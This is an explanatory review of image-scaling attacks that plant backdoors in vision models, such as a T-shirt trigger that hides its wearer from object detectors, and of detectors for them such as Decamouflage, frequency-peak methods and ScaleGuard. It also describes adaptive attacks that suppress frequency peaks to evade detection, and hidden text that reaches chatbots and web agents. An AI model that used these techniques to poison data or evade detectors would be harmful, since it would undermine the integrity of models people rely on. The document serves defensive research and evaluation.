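Guo and colleagues group backdoor attacks by whether the attacker can change labels. They place Quiring and Rieck's method among the attacks that use wrong labels, as one of several ways to make a trigger less visible. This fits the black-square trigger but leaves out the overlay attack, which keeps every label correct.

Like Pin-Yu Chen, they object that the method works only where software scales the images first. They add that the attacker has to know how the software scales them, which is harder for outsiders than for the insider Quiring and Rieck had in mind.

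Several of the alternatives in the survey do not depend on scaling. One warps the image almost imperceptibly, and its success rate was close to 100% on four image datasets. Another adds a faint pattern of noise, which Guo and colleagues say works only in digital files and not on physical objects. An attacker who wants to use an ordinary object as a trigger and hide it in the training data still has a reason to choose the scaling attack.

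### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

*TransCAB* (2022) applied this idea to object detectors, which find the objects in a picture and draw a box around each. The trigger was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it, meant to make the detector overlook anyone who wore it.

Developers train an object detector on boxes as well as labels. If an attacker hid one picture inside an unrelated one, boxes that fit the visible picture would be in the wrong places on the hidden one. The researchers therefore photographed a scene with a person in the T-shirt and used an editing tool to replace that person with background. They used the edited photograph as the source image and the original as the target image.

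An annotator can correctly mark every object visible in the resulting attack image. After scaling, the person in the T-shirt reappears without a box, so the detector learns to treat anyone wearing such a T-shirt as background. When the researchers used unrelated source images instead, the detector still missed the wearer, but it also missed other people and often bicycles whenever the T-shirt was in view.

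They poisoned 20 of 14,041 training images, or 0.14%, and tested the detectors on 16 videos with 10,798 frames. The result depended heavily on which images were poisoned. Among ten random sets of 20, one made the detector YOLOv4 miss the wearer 58.99% of the time and another 94.26%. In the weaker set, more people had their backs to the camera, so the bear was out of sight. Three sets with mostly front views and a more even mix of scenes all had average miss rates of about 90% or more, although the rate for single videos ranged from 52% to 100%.

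The same poisoned images often worked on a related detector but not on a very different one. One set had a success rate of 91.59% on YOLOv4 and 86.41% on the older YOLOv3. Another had a rate of 95.19% on YOLOv4 but only 36.08% on CenterNet, which finds objects in a different way. The rate on CenterNet rose to 98% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned. The scaling attack does not depend on the network, as long as the input size is the same, but networks differ in how readily they learn from a few poisoned images.

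The researchers also tried to make detectors label the wearer as a dining table. Twenty images were enough for about 93% success with the Faster R-CNN detector, while CenterNet stayed below 80% even with 0.5% of the data poisoned. They attribute this to how detectors sample a picture during training. Most of the samples are background, so a detector has many more chances to learn to label a person as background than as a table.

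*TransCAB* uses 20 images with correct annotations, so it avoids the two weaknesses that would most likely give away the insider in the workshop paper. The researchers did not test whether human annotators would notice anything. In their example pictures, the hidden person was slightly visible on close inspection at a scaling ratio of 3 and harder to see at 5.

They tested Decamouflage, a 2021 system for detecting image-scaling attacks, on 34 attack images and 34 benign ones. Its first method scales an image down and up again and compares the result with the original. With a threshold they chose themselves, it flagged 19 attack images and no benign ones. A second method, which compares the image with a filtered copy, missed all 34 attack images. A third, which looks for unusual frequencies, flagged 24 attack images but also 19 benign ones.

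The first two methods did poorly because the source and target images differ only by one person. The third method's false alarms may be partly due to how the test images were made. The researchers suspect that the editing tool altered the frequencies of the benign images, and ordinary photographs have not been through such a tool. All these rates are rough because there were only 34 images of each kind.

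Preventing the attack was easier. The researchers recommend choosing an unusual input size for the detector, or scaling each image to a random intermediate size first. They report that this step destroyed the hidden picture in their experiments, provided the intermediate size was not a whole multiple of the final one.

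## Detecting manipulated images: what failed in 2020 and what works better

A developer who switches to area scaling or the median filter stops hidden content from reaching the network but does not learn that someone put it there. The poisoned files stay in the collection, and the next team that downloads them may use a weaker scaling algorithm. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* gives this as a reason to detect attack images as well as block them. Anyone who publishes an image collection, or trains on a public one, may want to know whether someone tampered with it, and detection can help track down the attacker. Quiring, Müller and Rieck add that area scaling is slower than the vulnerable algorithms, and that some companies use closed systems whose scaling step they cannot change.

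### The down-and-up test

The team that discovered the scaling attack also suggested a way to detect it. The defender scales the suspicious image A down to the network's input size, scales the result D back up to the original size, and compares this copy, A′, with A. The copy of an unmanipulated image loses some fine detail but still shows the same picture, whereas the copy of an attack image shows the hidden content. In the nearest-neighbour example, the row of eight pixels 0, 200, 200, 200, 0, 200, 200, 200 shrinks to 0, 0 and scales back up to eight zeros.

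The team proposed two ways to compare A with A′. For the histogram comparison, the defender converts both pictures to shades of grey and counts how many pixels have each of the 256 brightness levels. That gives two lists of 256 numbers, u and v, and their cosine similarity is

(u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if the pictures have no brightness level in common. The attack row has two pixels at 0 and six at 200, while its copy has eight at 0, so the similarity is

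(2 · 8 + 6 · 0) / (√40 · 8) ≈ 0.32

An untouched row of eight 200s scores 1. The colour-scattering comparison uses distances instead of counts, so it takes some account of where the pixels are. For each brightness level, the defender calculates the average distance of the pixels at that level from the centre of the image, and again compares the two lists.

Quiring and Rieck ran both comparisons on their poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Neither reliably detected a hidden black square in training or test images, because the square is too small. In the 2023 paper's version, it covers 225 of the scaled image's 50,176 pixels, or less than half a percent. The rest of A′ looks the same as it would for an unmodified image, and unmodified images already vary in how much detail they lose.

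An overlay changes the whole picture and is easier to detect. At a 1% false positive rate, the histogram comparison detected 94.5% of the images with a hidden overlay, and colour scattering detected 48.2%.

A histogram records only how many pixels are dark or bright, so two very different pictures can have the same histogram. Quiring and Rieck's adaptive attack exploits this by adjusting the hidden picture until its histogram resembles the visible picture's. The match is never exact and works best when the two pictures already have similar colours, so their attacker prepared many images and kept the best. Detection rates fell markedly for both the histogram and colour-scattering comparisons, although the attack did not specifically target colour scattering. The poisoning worked almost as well as before.

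### Decamouflage

*Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), the system that later missed many of the T-shirt images, combines three tests and goes with the majority result. The first is the down-and-up test with different comparisons, using either the mean squared error between the pixels or SSIM, a measure of similarity in brightness, contrast and structure. The second replaces each pixel with the darkest one in its neighbourhood, which tends to bring out the hidden picture, and compares the result with the original. The third counts bright points in the image's frequency spectrum and flags the image if there is more than one.

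Kim and colleagues chose their thresholds on one image collection and tested them on another, with 1,000 benign and 1,000 attack images. The majority vote classified 99.9% of the images correctly, and 99.8% when the thresholds were chosen without any attack images, which is closer to a real defender's situation. The individual tests took between 3 and 174 milliseconds per image on an ordinary PC, so the slowest would take about two days to check a million images.

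All these attack images hid a complete, unrelated picture. Kim and colleagues discussed backdoors, but their example also replaces the whole image. The attacker hides a photograph of Alice in black-framed glasses inside a photograph of the administrator and labels it "administrator". This avoids the wrong label that could expose Quiring and Rieck's insider, because an auditor sees the administrator's face with the administrator's name. But it changes the entire image, which is the kind of change Decamouflage detects best.

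Kim and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. They argued that a majority vote is harder to evade than a single test, and they examined the attack images that had gone undetected. Three commercial recognition services mostly failed to recognize the intended target in these images, so the attacks had mostly failed anyway. This is reassuring about attacks that escape detection by accident, but it is little evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker who sets out to evade it.

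### Peaks at predictable places

Quiring, Müller and Rieck started from the fact that a scaling algorithm uses regularly spaced pixels. An attacker has to change those pixels, so the changes form a regular grid.

Any picture can be described as a sum of waves, and its frequency spectrum shows how strong each wave is. In an image m pixels wide, a pattern that repeats every β pixels goes through m/β cycles. Since β is the scaling ratio, m/β is the width of the scaled image, m′. The attack therefore adds peaks to the spectrum at

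m′, 2m′, 3m′, …

cycles, up to half the width of the original, and likewise in the vertical direction. If the software scales a photograph from 1,792 to 224 pixels, the peaks appear at 224, 448, 672 and 896 cycles. The defender knows both sizes and can calculate these positions without looking at the picture.

Decamouflage counts bright points anywhere in the spectrum, but unmanipulated images can have them too. Quiring and his co-authors show a car whose radiator grille produces several. Their peak-spectrum method looks only around the expected positions and ranks the average strength there against the rest of the spectrum. Their peak-distance method finds the strongest point in the region around each expected position and measures its distance from that position.

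In their other approach, the defender cleans the image with the selective median filter and checks how much it has changed. To find small triggers, the defender divides the image into patches and looks for one that changed far more than the others. The researchers tried this on the scaled copies and on the full-size images, where they compared only the pixels that the scaling algorithm uses.

### The ImageNet test

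For each of seven combinations of library and scaling algorithm, the researchers took 585 attack images that had worked and stayed hidden, and 585 other, unmanipulated photographs. They used half of each set to choose a threshold that gave 1% false positives and tested on the other half. They then repeated the test with a black square hidden in the same 585 source photographs.

The paper mostly reports accuracy, the share of all images that a method classifies correctly. A detector that calls every image innocent catches nothing but still has an accuracy of 50%, because half of the images are innocent. With equal numbers of both kinds,

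detection rate = 2 · accuracy − 1 + false-positive rate

For the best result on hidden squares (89.81% accuracy with 1.07% false positives), this gives 0.7962 + 0.0107, or about 81%. The last column below lists these results.

| Method | Accuracy, whole image replaced | Accuracy, 30% overlay | Accuracy, hidden square | Hidden squares caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak spectrum | 99.90% | 99.71% | 89.81% | 81% |
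| Peak distance | 100% | 99.73% | 80.98% | 63% |
| Cleaned image, patches at full size | 96.54% | 60% or less | 76.38% | 54% |
| Cleaned image, patches after scaling | 49.95% | 60% or less | 75.72% | 53% |
| Cleaned image, compared as a whole (median filter, SSIM) | 99.80% | 93.47% | 50.15% | 1% |
| Down-and-up, histogram | 98.85% | 92.54% | 50.44% | 2% |
| Down-and-up, colour scattering | 55.88% | 60% or less | 51.56% | 4% |
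| Decamouflage's count of bright points | 50.00% | 60% or less | 50.00% | 0% |

Quiring, Müller and Rieck write that the cleaned-image approach detects "at least three out of four" local attacks, but that figure is its accuracy, 76.38%. It caught only about 54% of the attacks. The slides for *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* also label the accuracy figures "Detection rate". The paper gives true detection rates for combinations of methods, and these confirm the arithmetic behind the 54% estimate. One combination caught 86.01% of the hidden squares with 2.00% false positives, for an accuracy of 92.00%.

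Quiring and Rieck had found hidden squares easier to see than hidden overlays, but the frequency methods detected overlays more reliably. These methods add up faint traces from the whole image, so they found nearly every overlay but missed about a fifth or more of the squares.

Decamouflage's tests did much worse here than in its own paper. The accuracy of the darkest-neighbour test with SSIM fell from 99.3% to 85.15%, perhaps partly because the new test used many scaling ratios and only well-hidden attacks. The test that counts bright points raised no alarms. Natural peaks like those of the radiator grille would cause false alarms, so they cannot explain the missed attacks. When the researchers replaced the fixed limit with one derived from their data, its accuracy on whole-image attacks rose to 76.72%.

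The two teams also disagree about PSNR, the similarity measure in decibels. Kim and colleagues rejected it because innocent and attack images had overlapping values, and recommended the mean squared error (MSE) instead. But PSNR is calculated from that error:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255) − 10 · log₁₀(MSE)

A larger error always means a lower PSNR, so any threshold on one corresponds to a threshold on the other that detects the same images. Quiring and his co-authors suspect that the earlier evaluation contained a programming mistake, an integer overflow. In their own test, both measures had an accuracy of 98.54%.

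Detection also depends on the trigger and the scaling algorithm. The peak-spectrum method had an accuracy of 93.03% for a black circle, which was larger than the square, but only 78.77% for a rainbow-coloured box. Assuming the same 1% of false positives, it caught about 87% of the circles and 59% of the boxes. With TensorFlow and the black square, the peak-spectrum method's accuracy rose from 84.81% for nearest-neighbour scaling to 93.52% for bicubic, while the full-size patch comparison's accuracy fell from 86.18% to 61.95%. Bicubic scaling forces the attacker to change more pixels, which strengthens the peaks but also makes the image harder for the median filter to repair.

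### When the attacker knows the detector

An attacker can calculate where the peaks will be as easily as the defender can. Quiring, Müller and Rieck therefore tested two adaptive attacks. One weakens the peaks to mislead the peak-spectrum method, and the other adds stronger peaks elsewhere to mislead the peak-distance method.

When Quiring and Rieck removed the peaks completely, the accuracy of the peak-spectrum method fell to about 33%. The figures fit a test with all 585 attack images and 293 innocent ones. 293 out of 878 is 33.37%, exactly the accuracy they report for whole-image attacks, so the detector had classified every image as innocent. They remark that a defender could invert the threshold and be right 66.63% of the time, but this would not help because the inverted detector would flag every image.

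Suppressing the peaks reduced the success rate of whole-image attacks, measured by VGG19's five most probable answers, from 100% to 72.63%, and the pictures lost brightness and contrast. It affected hidden backdoors much less. Their success rate stayed between 77% and 78% at every suppression strength, and the similarity between source and attack image fell from 43.7 to 32.8 decibels, which still counts as a strong match. Adding peaks also made the hidden squares practically undetectable by the peak-distance method, but it changed the images more, with a similarity of 22.8 decibels at the mildest setting.

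Ordinary JPEG compression makes hidden triggers harder to detect. At a quality setting of 50, whole-image attacks succeeded only 24.32% of the time, and the peak-spectrum method still detected nearly all of them. Backdoor attacks still succeeded 74% of the time, and the method's accuracy on them dropped to 70.92%. If the test used the same 585 attack and 293 innocent images, the method detected about 57% of the attack images.

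The researchers support the cleaned-image approach with an argument rather than an experiment. To keep the median filter from changing the picture, an attacker would have to alter the neighbouring pixels too, and the USENIX paper had shown that this makes the attack visible. They make a similar argument for the down-and-up test. Enlarging an image uses each of its pixels several times, so whatever appears in D must also appear in A′. This helps only if the comparison detects the difference, which the histogram failed to do in 2020. A pixel-by-pixel measure such as PSNR is safer because it takes each pixel's position into account.

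The argument is weaker for small triggers, because the defender has to divide the picture into patches. An attacker could spread a trigger over several patches so that none stands out. The researchers mention this possibility but did not test it.

They recommend combining frequency analysis with the cleaned-image approach. This is convincing for whole-image attacks, since one combination of four methods made no mistakes in the ordinary test and an adaptive attacker would have to defeat both approaches. If the attacker hides a square and suppresses its peaks, only the patch comparison remains, and it misses nearly half of the squares even when nobody is trying to evade it.

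### Text that appears at small sizes

The textured scenes of Zhao and colleagues require a different kind of detector, because the hidden text does not depend on a grid of altered pixels. Area scaling and a median filter each reduced the attack success rate only from 68% to 67%.

Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, has a model read the text in the 512-pixel image and in nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three scaling algorithms. It rejects the image if text that is absent from the large version appears consistently in the small ones. ScaleGuard rejected 28 of 70 attack images and none of 70 comparable clean ones, reducing the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. The researchers then retrained their image generator on pictures that had evaded the detector. ScaleGuard rejected only 11 of 40 new attack images, but still reduced the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%.

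With no false alarms on only 70 clean images, the real false-positive rate could still be as high as about 4%. ScaleGuard also needs ten readings per image, which would take a lot of computation for a large training set. It suits a chatbot or web agent that receives one picture at a time.

### Checks after scaling

A simpler check is to look at the images after scaling. The black square is then as obvious as in ordinary poisoning, and the overlay is faint but visible, as it would be without the scaling attack.

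A person checking for manipulated images has to see exactly what the network receives. A photo viewer usually shrinks large pictures to a different size than the network's input, and perhaps with a different algorithm, so it may show the innocent version. Trail of Bits found a similar mismatch in Vertex AI Studio, a Google tool for developers, which displayed the full-size picture while the model received the scaled one. Developers therefore need to save and inspect the output of their own scaling step, and to repeat the check if they change the library or the input size.

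In a large collection, a detector can narrow down which scaled images to inspect. Suppose 20 of 10,000 training images contain a hidden square and the attacker has suppressed the peaks. If the full-size patch comparison works as well as it did in the ImageNet test, it will flag about 11 of the 20 and about 93 clean images. An inspector can look at 104 scaled copies in a few minutes, and one black square on a mislabelled picture is enough to show that someone has tampered with the collection.

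Developers can also apply ordinary defences against poisoning to the scaled data or the finished model. Quiring and Rieck mention Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for finding backdoors in trained networks. Hiding the trigger should not affect such a method, because the scaled images are almost the same whether or not the trigger was hidden. But they did not test these defences, and they point to research on backdoors designed to evade them.
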